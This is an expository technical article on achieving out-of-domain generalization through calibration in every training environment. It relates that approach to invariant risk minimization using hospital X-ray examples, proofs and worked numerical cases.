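# Calibration across training environments as a route to out-of-domain generalization

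## Environments, spurious features, calibration and invariant risk minimization

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, usually by attaching a probability to each. A hospital might use one to estimate the probability of lung cancer from a patient's records and chest X-ray. Such a classifier often does well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data and worse elsewhere. Out-of-domain (OOD) generalization is good performance in places that supplied no training data. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) proposed to pursue it through calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They proposed calibrating the classifier separately at every training hospital, on the theory that a classifier calibrated at all of them is probably not relying on local quirks. The proposal grew out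 of research on invariance, whose best-known method is invariant risk minimization (IRM).

### Hospitals as environments

An environment, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Here each hospital is an environment. Write $X$ for the information about a patient, $Y$ for the diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and $E$ for the hospital. Training data come from a few hospitals, and the classifier $f$ has to work at others. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, express the aim as a worst case. The quantity to minimize is the largest expected loss over all the environments one might meet, including those without data:

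$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f),\qquad R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)].$$

A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. In the lung cancer example of Wald and colleagues, the environments are hospitals. Smoking is a cause of the disease, and infections visible on the chest X-ray are effects of it. The share of smokers may differ between hospitals, but the influence of smoking on cancer does not, and neither does the way cancer shows up in an X-ray. Technicians also leave marks on X-rays, and these marks are spurious because they follow local habit. Formally, a representation $\Phi(X)$ contains a spurious correlation if the label $Y$ still depends on the environment $E$ once $\Phi(X)$ is known. For example, for someone who has seen only the mark, learning which hospital took the X-ray changes the odds of illness. The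 definition assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital does not directly influence the diagnosis.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC, the probability that a random ill patient scores above a random healthy one, was 0.931 on new patients from the two systems combined and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the 0.931 evidently came from telling the hospitals apart.

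A second network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token probably would not have prevented this, since most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how far apart the pneumonia rates of the two hospital systems were. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on its own hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because the data there held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de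 Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten publicly available models for tissue images and found that all ten strongly encode the medical centre. Errors in classifying cancer types came from confusion with images of other types from the same centre.

### Calibration and sharpness

A classifier can still rank patients well at a new hospital when its scores no longer correspond to the same risks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH X-rays and tested it on Stanford X-rays. It still ranked patients for edema with an AUC above 0.82. However, at the cutoff chosen on NIH data, it caught 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Edema was present in 121 of the 720 Stanford test images, compared with 484 of 21,834 at NIH, so a score that corresponded to a small risk at NIH plausibly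 corresponded to a much larger one at Stanford.

Calibration is the property that ties scores to risks. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p]=p.$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 are ill. Calibration is defined over a particular population, so a classifier calibrated on one population need not be calibrated on another. In an example from Wald and colleagues, patients with a score of 0.9 have an illness rate of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at another. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, the score matches the illness rate in the pooled data but not at either hospital. Multi-domain calibration is stricter and requires that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p,E=e]=p$ for each training environment $e$. Real classifiers can fall far short of this. A calibrated classifier has a slope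 of 1 on a plot of observed against predicted frequency, but Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 when they applied a network trained at Mount Sinai to NIH patients, and 10.4 when they applied one trained at NIH to Mount Sinai patients.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it from each prediction's confidence, which is the probability attached to the predicted class. One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

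$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take 200 patients whose predictions fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Patients | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is (60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.06. This number is convenient, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates like this one are biased, and that the bias does not reliably vanish with more data.

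Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were badly overconfident. Later findings are more mixed. According to Berta and colleagues, models trained in a single pass over very large datasets are often well calibrated without further work, but tend to lose that calibration when developers fine-tune them for a specific task.

Good calibration does not make a classifier useful. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are ill and the classifier outputs 0.2 for everyone. Only one score ever occurs, and exactly 20% of the patients with that score are ill, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. It is also worthless, because it cannot tell any patient from any other. What it lacks is sharpness, the extent to which predictions move away from the overall average. Squared error shows how the two properties combine. Writing $C=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]$ for the true illness rate behind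 each score,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\text{Var}(C)}_{\text{sharpness}}.$$

The constant classifier has no calibration error and no sharpness, so its loss equals the uncertainty, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A calibrated classifier that outputs 0.65 for a quarter of the patients and 0.05 for the rest has a sharpness of 0.0675, which lowers its loss to 0.0925. Berta and colleagues give the same decomposition for other common losses, including cross-entropy. The terminology varies between papers. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) calls sharpness "resolution", and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces how "sharpness" once referred to what most authors now call refinement loss.

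### Pooled training and the search for invariance

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all hospitals and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. If each hospital contributes the same amount of data, this means minimizing $\sum_e R^e(f)$.

An invented example shows how a classifier trained on pooled data can fail at a new hospital. Half the patients are ill at each of two equally large hospitals, A and B. A shadow on the X-ray matches the diagnosis (present in the ill, absent in the healthy) for 75% of patients at every hospital. A technician's mark matches it for 90% of patients at A and 70% at B, and for a given diagnosis the mark and the shadow vary independently. In the pooled data, the mark matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, so the most accurate classifier follows the mark whenever the two disagree and scores 80%. At hospital C, the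 mark matches for only 30% of patients, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 30%. A classifier that used only the shadow would still score 75% there.

The training data showed that the mark was less reliable at B than at A, but pooling the data discards this warning. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling data from different sources for this reason. They also show that minimizing the loss at the worst training environment does not solve the problem, because (under mild conditions) the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Lower training error does not help either. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes the hypothesis that networks learn a simple rule covering most training examples and memorize the exceptions. Such a network could reach zero training error at A and B by following the mark and memorizing the patients the mark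 misclassifies.

The idea of using differences between environments as information comes from causal inference. The distribution of a target, given all of its direct causes, stays the same when somebody intervenes on any variable except the target itself. Economists had discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a method. Given data from several settings, the method tests whether each set of predictors has the same relation to the target in every setting, and keeps the sets that pass. Variables common to all the remaining sets are direct causes, with a controlled probability of error.

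Their method would keep smoking but could drop the infections on the X-ray, which are effects of the disease. Wald and colleagues count the infections as stable because, in their model, a change of hospital does not change how the disease appears. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which mechanisms differ between environments. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, and the number of sets to test doubles with each added variable, so it cannot be used on raw images, where the inputs are thousands of pixels.

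Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for such inputs. Instead of selecting variables, it learns a representation $\Phi$, and the requirement is that one and the same classifier $w$, placed on top of $\Phi$, is the best possible at every training hospital:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

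If $\Phi$ keeps only the mark, the best prediction for a marked patient is 90% at A and 70% at B, so no single $w$ is optimal at both. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shadow, the best prediction is 75% at both. For squared and cross-entropy loss, the constraint means that $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]$ must be equal across environments for every value $h$ that occurs in them. This approach assumes, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states, that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relations stay the same. If the mark had matched the diagnosis for 80% of patients at both A and B, the constraint would not have excluded it.

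In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious feature $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing on both gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the effect. With $\sigma^2=10$ these are about 0.09 and 0.91, and with $\sigma^2=20$ about 0.05 and 0.95. Least squares puts nearly all the weight on the effect, so its prediction is badly wrong in an environment where something sets $X_2$ to a million.

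### From the IRM problem to the IRMv1 penalty

The IRM problem is hard to solve because it has two levels, with a minimization inside every constraint. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier at each hospital, and $\Phi$ changes at every step of training. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) describes a family of approximations that researchers have devised in response, starting with the original, IRMv1.

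Arjovsky and colleagues begin the derivation by trading the constraint for a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal at hospital $e$. With squared loss and a linear $w$, the optimum has a closed form,

$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y],$$

and the obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w-w^e_\Phi\|^2$. It behaves badly. Let $\Phi$ multiply the spurious feature by a number $c$. As $c$ shrinks, the optimal classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty does not fall smoothly to zero but jumps at $c=0$, exactly the value one hopes to reach. Undoing the matrix inversion gives a smooth alternative, $\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\|^2$, which is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

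There is still a loophole. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by it leaves every prediction unchanged and sends the penalty toward zero. Fixing $w$ in advance closes the loophole, and $\Phi$ can absorb the difference. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number fixed at 1 is enough. $\Phi$ is then the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy scale that multiplies its output. With squared loss,

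$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[(w\Phi-Y)^2]\Big|_{w=1}=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\bigr),$$

which is the quantity inside the smooth penalty, up to the factor 2. The penalty is therefore a squared gradient of the loss, and in that form it carries over to any convex loss:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Bigl[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

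The gradient at a hospital is zero when rescaling all the scores by any common factor would not lower the loss there. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this condition relative to ordinary predictive loss.

Hospitals A and B can serve as a check, with $\Phi$ as the log-odds of illness and cross-entropy as the loss. A rule based on the mark alone, fitted to the pooled data, outputs $\pm\ln 4\approx\pm1.386$, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. Where the mark matches the diagnosis at rate $q$, the gradient is $1.386\,(0.8-q)$. This is −0.139 at A, where the scores should be more extreme, and +0.139 at B, where they should be less extreme. These gradients cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM makes no correction, but the sum of their squares gives a penalty of 0.038. A rule based on the shadow alone has zero gradient at both hospitals. Its loss summed over A and B is higher than the mark rule's (1.125 against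 1.001), but its IRMv1 objective is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.2.

A predictor that outputs zero for everyone also has zero gradient, but the ordinary loss term penalizes it. The more serious weakness is that IRMv1 replaces a whole classifier with one scale. The gradient averages over all patients at a hospital, so errors at high scores can offset errors at low ones. Wald and colleagues report that, on small constructed problems, IRMv1 can select a predictor that still uses the spurious feature.

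## Theory: why calibration in every environment implies invariance

IRMv1 tests a predictor with one number per hospital. Calibration is a finer test because it compares predictions with outcomes separately at each score. In the earlier example, patients who score 0.9 have an illness rate of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another. No single adjustment of the score can make it right at both. Changing 0.9 to 0.85 makes it right at the first hospital but ten points too low at the second. The features behind the 0.9 are associated with different risks at different hospitals, as happens with spurious features.

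Wald and colleagues turned this observation into a lemma, which holds for any binary classifier, and two theorems, which hold only for linear models with Gaussian data.

### Lemma 1 and its proof

Multi-domain calibration requires the illness rate behind every score $p$ to equal $p$ at each training hospital. A classifier $f$ is invariant if that rate is merely the same at any two training hospitals $i$ and $j$ where the score occurs:

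$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p,\,E=i]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p,\,E=j].$$

Invariance requires patients with the same score to have the same illness rate at both hospitals, but that rate need not equal the score. If 85% of the patients with a score of 0.9 were ill at both hospitals, the classifier could be invariant but would not be calibrated. Since $Y$ takes only two values, its mean determines its whole distribution. Once we know an invariant classifier's score for a patient, knowing the hospital therefore tells us nothing more about the diagnosis. The classifier's output thus meets the earlier definition of a representation without spurious correlations.

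Lemma 1 connects calibration and invariance. In one direction, if $f$ is calibrated at both $i$ and $j$, then both sides of the invariance equation equal $p$, so $f$ is invariant.

Conversely, a single remapping $g$ of the scores can calibrate an invariant classifier $f$ at every training hospital without raising the squared error at any of them. Let $g(p)$ be the illness rate among patients with score $p$, which invariance guarantees is the same at every hospital. Patients who receive the new score $r$ had one or more old scores, and at every hospital a share $r$ of the patients with each of those old scores is ill. So a share $r$ of the whole group is ill, and $g\circ f$ is calibrated.

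For the squared error, look at the patients at one hospital who share an old score. The single number with the lowest squared error for them is their illness rate, and $g$ assigns exactly that. The saving at hospital $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2\mid E=e]-\mathbb{E}[(Y-g(f(X)))^2\mid E=e]=\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-g(f(X)))^2\mid E=e]\ \ge 0.$$

If 85% of patients who score 0.9 are ill at both hospitals, changing their score to 0.85 lowers their mean squared error by $0.05^2=0.0025$ at each. This remapping also cannot increase the number of wrong diagnoses, provided one predicts illness when the new score exceeds one half.

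Using the same $g$ at every hospital matters because a new hospital has supplied no labels for fitting its own. With enough labelled patients, we can calibrate any classifier at a single hospital by fitting a remapping there, but only a remapping that already works everywhere is useful at a new one.

Research on fairness contains nearly the same lemma, with demographic groups in place of hospitals. A score satisfies "sufficiency" if, given the score, the outcome is independent of the group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that calibration within every group implies sufficiency, and that the converse holds up to a relabelling of the score. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) adds a result that complicates the OOD argument. If a score's loss is close to that of $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,A]$, the best predictor that knows both the features $X$ and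 the group $A$, then the score is nearly calibrated in every group without any special effort. But that best predictor can treat each group differently, so a classifier could become calibrated at every training hospital by recognizing the hospital rather than by ignoring local quirks. In an extreme case from the same paper, predicting the average outcome of each person's group satisfies both calibration and sufficiency but is a poor predictor.

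### The IRM constraint with the score as the representation

IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ on top of which one classifier $w$ is optimal at every training hospital. Suppose that the representation is the score itself, $\Phi(X)=f(X)$, and that $w$ may be any function of it. Finding the best $w$ at hospital $e$ then splits into separate problems, one for each score $z$. For each, one chooses the number $\omega$ that minimizes

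$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\omega,Y)\mid f(X)=z,\,E=e].$$

With squared loss, the best $\omega$ is the illness rate $m$ among patients with that score at that hospital. With cross-entropy loss, and $\omega$ expressed as log-odds, it is $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$. In both cases a different $m$ gives a different best $\omega$. A single $w$ that is optimal at all hospitals therefore exists if and only if $m$ is the same at every hospital where $z$ occurs. This is the definition of an invariant classifier, so the original IRM constraint and the invariance in Lemma 1 are the same condition.

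*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves the equivalence for general representations. It also covers the case where everyone with a certain score is ill. The best log-odds are then infinite and no optimal $w$ exists, so the paper instead requires $w$ to come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

A classifier is calibrated when the best shared $w$ leaves its score unchanged. For squared loss, the remapping $g$ in Lemma 1 is the optimal $w$. A calibrated classifier needs no remapping at any training hospital.

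IRMv1 weakens the constraint by restricting $w$ to a constant that multiplies the score. Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies the weaker one, and they give examples that satisfy only the weaker one. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) had already linked IRM to fairness, noting that the IRMv1 penalty reduces the gap in sufficiency between groups when the representation is a single number. It also mentions multicalibration, which requires calibration over many overlapping groups.

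### The causal graph

A score that is calibrated at every training hospital is also calibrated at a new hospital whose patients are a mixture of the training populations. Among patients with score $p$, a share $p$ is ill in each part of the mixture, and hence in the whole. Extending calibration to any other hospital requires an assumption about what can change between hospitals.

Wald and colleagues state their assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that changing one variable may change the distribution of another:

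$$E\rightarrow X_{\text{causal}}\rightarrow Y\rightarrow X_{\text{stable}},\qquad Y\rightarrow X_{\text{spurious}}\leftarrow E.$$

In the lung cancer example, $X_{\text{causal}}$ represents smoking, $X_{\text{stable}}$ the infections visible on the X-ray, and $X_{\text{spurious}}$ the technicians' marks. Nobody has to know in advance which features belong to which group. The graph may also contain arrows from the causal features to the other two groups.

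The graph has no hidden variables and, most importantly, no arrow from $E$ to $Y$. With such an arrow, the risk for patients with identical records could change arbitrarily at a new hospital, and no amount of training data would help.

Under these assumptions, patients with the same smoking status and infections have the same risk of illness at every hospital, while the risk associated with a mark varies between hospitals. A classifier that ignores the marks, which are spurious, can still be miscalibrated if it uses infections but not smoking. If smoking is more common at one hospital, more of its patients are ill, and the same infection corresponds to a higher risk there.

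### Theorem 1: classification with stable and spurious effects

The graph shows why a classifier that uses no spurious features can be invariant. To justify training with calibration, we need to show the reverse, that a classifier calibrated at enough hospitals uses no spurious features. Wald and colleagues prove this in a simplified model without causal features.

It is convenient to write the label as $Y=1$ for ill and $Y=-1$ for healthy. The share of ill patients, $\eta$, is the same at every hospital. Given the label $y$, the stable and spurious features at hospital $i$ are independent and Gaussian:

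$$X_{\text{st}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{st}},\Sigma_{\text{st}}),\qquad X_{\text{sp}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

The mean $\mu_{\text{st}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{st}}$ of the stable features are the same in every hospital, while the mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ of the spurious features vary. A linear classifier computes $s=w^\top x+b$ and turns $s$ into a probability with an invertible function such as the logistic function.

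Theorem 1 assumes $d$ spurious features and more than $2d$ training environments in "general position", which rules out special coincidences between environments. If a linear classifier is calibrated in all of these environments, its weight on every spurious feature is zero. It is then also calibrated in every other environment of the model, since it uses only features whose relation to the label never changes. A classifier with any non-zero spurious weight can have arbitrarily high loss in a new environment that reverses and magnifies the spurious correlation.

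The proof starts from the distribution of $s$. At hospital $i$ and for label $y$, $s$ is Gaussian with mean $b+y\,m_i$ and variance $v_i$, where

$$m_i=w_{\text{st}}^\top\mu_{\text{st}}+w_{\text{sp}}^\top\mu_i,\qquad v_i=w_{\text{st}}^\top\Sigma_{\text{st}}w_{\text{st}}+w_{\text{sp}}^\top\Sigma_iw_{\text{sp}}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of illness for a patient with a given $s$:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,\,E=i)}{P(Y=-1\mid s,\,E=i)}=\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+2\,\frac{m_i}{v_i}\,(s-b).$$

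A calibrated classifier assigns the same odds to the same $s$ at every hospital. Only $m_i/v_i$ can vary between hospitals in the formula, so this ratio must equal the same value $t$ at all of them. If $t$ is zero, the score contains no information about the label, so a calibrated classifier must be constant, with all weights zero.

If $t$ is not zero, multiply all weights by $t$. This multiplies $m_i$ by $t$ and $v_i$ by $t^2$, so the common ratio becomes 1 and $m_i=v_i$. Moving the stable terms to one side gives

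$$w_{\text{sp}}^\top\Sigma_iw_{\text{sp}}-\mu_i^\top w_{\text{sp}}=c\qquad\text{for every }i,$$

where $c$ depends only on the stable features. An equivalent way to write this is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma_iw_{\text{sp}}-\mu_i\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix}w_{\text{sp}}\\ -c\end{bmatrix}=0\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

The vector on the right is therefore perpendicular to one vector from each environment. If these environment vectors span all $d+1$ dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $w_{\text{sp}}=0$. General position requires the environment vectors to span all $d+1$ dimensions for every non-zero vector substituted for $w_{\text{sp}}$.

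The proof requires only that the ratios are equal, whatever their value, so it covers all invariant linear classifiers, including those that still need a remapping.

### A worked example with three hospitals

An invented example with one stable and one spurious feature illustrates the condition. At every hospital, half the patients are ill. The stable feature, the size of a shadow on the X-ray, has mean $\pm1$ (depending on the diagnosis) and variance 1 everywhere. The spurious feature, the brightness of a technician's mark, has mean $\pm1$ and variance 1 at North Hospital, but mean $\pm2$ and variance 4 at South Hospital. A logistic classifier fitted separately at each hospital would have a weight of 2 on the shadow at both, but a weight on the brightness of 2 at North and 1 at South.

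Let a single logistic classifier have weight $u$ on the shadow and $v$ on the brightness, with no intercept. Its log-odds are $s$, and by the formula above the true log-odds are $2(m_i/v_i)s$. It is calibrated exactly when $m_i/v_i=1/2$, which gives one equation per hospital:

$$\text{North: }\ 2(u+v)=u^2+v^2,\qquad \text{South: }\ 2(u+2v)=u^2+4v^2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2v=3v^2$, so $v$ is 0 or 2/3. With $v=0$, the shadow weight is 2 (or 0, for the classifier that outputs 50% for everyone). With $v=2/3$, the first equation becomes $u^2-2u-8/9=0$, with solutions $u\approx2.37$ and $u\approx-0.37$.

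The classifier with weights 2.37 and 0.67 is therefore perfectly calibrated at both hospitals and still uses the mark. Its accuracy is 89.1% at North and 91.3% at South, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses the shadow alone, so anyone choosing between the two on training data would prefer the one that uses the mark.

We now add East Hospital, where the brightness has mean $\mp1$ (marks are dimmer for ill patients) and variance 1. The table shows the proof's test for the classifier with weights 2.37 and 0.67.

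| Hospital | Brightness (mean, variance) | $m_i$ | $v_i$ | $m_i/v_i$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (1, 1) | 3.04 | 6.08 | 0.50 | 89.1% |
| South | (2, 4) | 3.71 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 91.3% |
| East | (−1, 1) | 1.71 | 6.08 | 0.28 | 75.6% |

At East, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an illness rate of only 77%. Calibration there requires $2(u-v)=u^2+v^2$. Subtracting this from North's equation leaves $4v=0$, so the brightness weight must be zero. The remaining useful classifier puts a weight of 2 on the shadow and is 84.1% accurate at all three hospitals.

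A third training hospital does not always rule out the spurious classifier. The classifier with weights 2.37 and 0.67 is calibrated at any hospital where the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the brightness satisfy $\sigma^2=3\mu-2$. North and South lie on this line, and adding more hospitals on it, such as one with mean 3 and variance 7, would leave the classifier calibrated at all of them. With a single spurious feature, general position means that the environments do not all lie on one slanted line in the plane of means and variances. East has mean $-1$ and variance 1, so it is off the line, where the variance would have to be $3\times(-1)-2=-5$.

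Wald and colleagues prove that, for any fixed means, the covariances that keep environments from being in general position have measure zero, so covariances drawn at random from a continuous distribution would do so with probability zero. The idea is to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. For a given candidate $w_{\text{sp}}$, the vectors of $k$ environments fail to span the space only if about $k-d$ separate equations hold, and the candidate has only $d$ coordinates that can be adjusted to satisfy them. When $k>2d$, $k-d$ exceeds $d$, so there are more equations than coordinates.

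Although coincidences have measure zero, a spurious classifier can be very hard to detect when the environments are close to one. A hospital with a mean of 3 and a variance of 6.5 is off the line, so together with North and South it rules out the spurious classifier in theory. But at that hospital a score of 0.9 from this classifier corresponds to an illness rate of 90.5%, and detecting so small an error would take a very large sample. The distance from a coincidence therefore matters in practice, and the theorem does not measure it.

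### Theorem 2: regression with causal features

Theorem 1 has no causal features such as smoking. Theorem 2 adds them, for an outcome that is a number instead of a category. At environment $i$ the model is

$$X_{\text{c}}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i^{\text{c}},\Sigma_i^{\text{c}}),\qquad Y=w_{\text{c}}^{*\top}X_{\text{c}}+\xi,\qquad X_{\text{sp}}=Y\mu_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is noise with the same variance everywhere and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with covariance $\Sigma_i$. The distribution of the causal features changes between environments, but the weights $w_{\text{c}}^*$ that link them to the outcome do not. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, combined with spurious effects of the outcome.

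Wald and colleagues call a predictor of numerical outcomes calibrated if the average outcome among cases with a given prediction equals that prediction, and if its estimate of the spread is right in the same sense. Suppose there are $d_{\text{c}}$ causal and $d_{\text{sp}}$ spurious features, and more than $\max\{d_{\text{c}}+2,\,d_{\text{sp}}\}$ training environments. Under conditions that again exclude special coincidences, a linear predictor calibrated in every environment must give the spurious features zero weight and the causal features the weights $w_{\text{c}}^*$. With more than $d_{\text{c}}+d_{\text{sp}}+1$ environments, calibration of the averages alone is enough.

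The second half of the conclusion is stronger than anything in Theorem 1, where a calibrated classifier could also output a constant. Here calibration rules out wrong weights because the inputs vary across environments. Suppose exposure to some toxin averages 3 units at one hospital and 5 at another, and severity equals exposure plus noise. The size of a mark equals severity at the first hospital and twice the severity at the second, plus noise. A predictor with weight $a$ on exposure and $b$ on the mark has an average prediction of $3a+3b$ at the first hospital and $5a+10b$ at the second. If the predictor is calibrated, these averages must match the average severities, 3 and 5. Dividing by 3 and 5 gives $a+b=1$ and $a+2b=1$, and the only solution is $a=1$, $b=0$.

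The general proof has more unknowns but works similarly. Since everything is Gaussian, the average outcome in each environment is a linear function of the prediction. Calibration forces these lines to share the same slope and intercept, which gives a system of linear equations whose only solution is the correct set of weights. The example also shows why the theorem needs side conditions. If exposure averaged zero at both hospitals, the two equations would reduce to $0=0$ and hold for any weights. The exact conditions are that the causal features' average contribution to the outcome is non-zero in every environment, and that the average outcome differs between at least two environments.

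Theorem 2 also applies to stable effects such as infections. Given the smoking and infection data, the distribution of the outcome is the same in every environment, so one can formally treat the infections as if they were causes. The theorem then covers the whole causal graph, but only for Gaussian variables and a numerical outcome.

### How many environments are enough

The most demanding assumption in both theorems is that the number of environments grows with the number of features. Arjovsky and colleagues have a similarly demanding requirement in their IRM guarantee for linear regression, which needs more than $d-r+d/r$ environments in a similar general position, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation (the number of independent directions it keeps). They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

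*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies IRM in a Gaussian model that Theorem 1 generalizes. In this model, the spurious features are uncorrelated given the label and have equal variance within each environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, subject to side conditions, IRM discards all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features. For the same case, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration needs two more environments than there are spurious features. The table compares the results for 10 spurious features and 5 stable or causal ones.

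| Result | Environments required | With 10 spurious and 5 other features |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, linear IRM | more than $d-r+d/r$ | 14 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM | more than $d_{\text{sp}}$ | 11 |
| Wald and colleagues, equal variances | at least $d_{\text{sp}}+2$ | 12 |
| Wald and colleagues, Theorem 1 | more than $2d_{\text{sp}}$ | 21 |
| Wald and colleagues, Theorem 2 | more than $\max\{d_{\text{c}}+2,\,d_{\text{sp}}\}$ | 11 |

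The figure of 21 is probably higher than necessary. The central equation in the proof of Theorem 1 gives one constraint per environment on $d+1$ unknowns (the spurious weights and $c$), so $d+2$ environments should normally be enough even when the variances are unequal.

Wald and colleagues conclude that calibration needs one more environment than IRM. They reason that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant classifiers, while minimizing the loss removes another. The example of North and South casts doubt on this. They are two environments with one spurious feature, so by that reasoning IRM should discard the brightness of the mark. But the classifier with weights 2.37 and 0.67 is calibrated at both hospitals, so it satisfies the IRM constraint, and minimizing the loss would select it because its loss is lower than that of a classifier that uses only the shadow.

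This does not contradict the IRM theorem, because North and South violate one of its side conditions on means and variances. A short calculation shows that the same condition fails for any $d_{\text{sp}}+1$ environments whose means span the space of spurious features. Both methods therefore seem to need the extra environment for a guarantee. Some instances do not need it, though. For example, East together with either North or South is enough to force the brightness weight to zero.

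In this model, calibration has no advantage over IRMv1 either, at least when half the cases are positive and the classifier has no intercept. The true log-odds are then always a multiple of $s$, so a logistic classifier's log-odds are either correct at every score or off by the same factor at every score, and the IRMv1 gradient detects that kind of error. The two methods can differ only when the factor varies from score to score.

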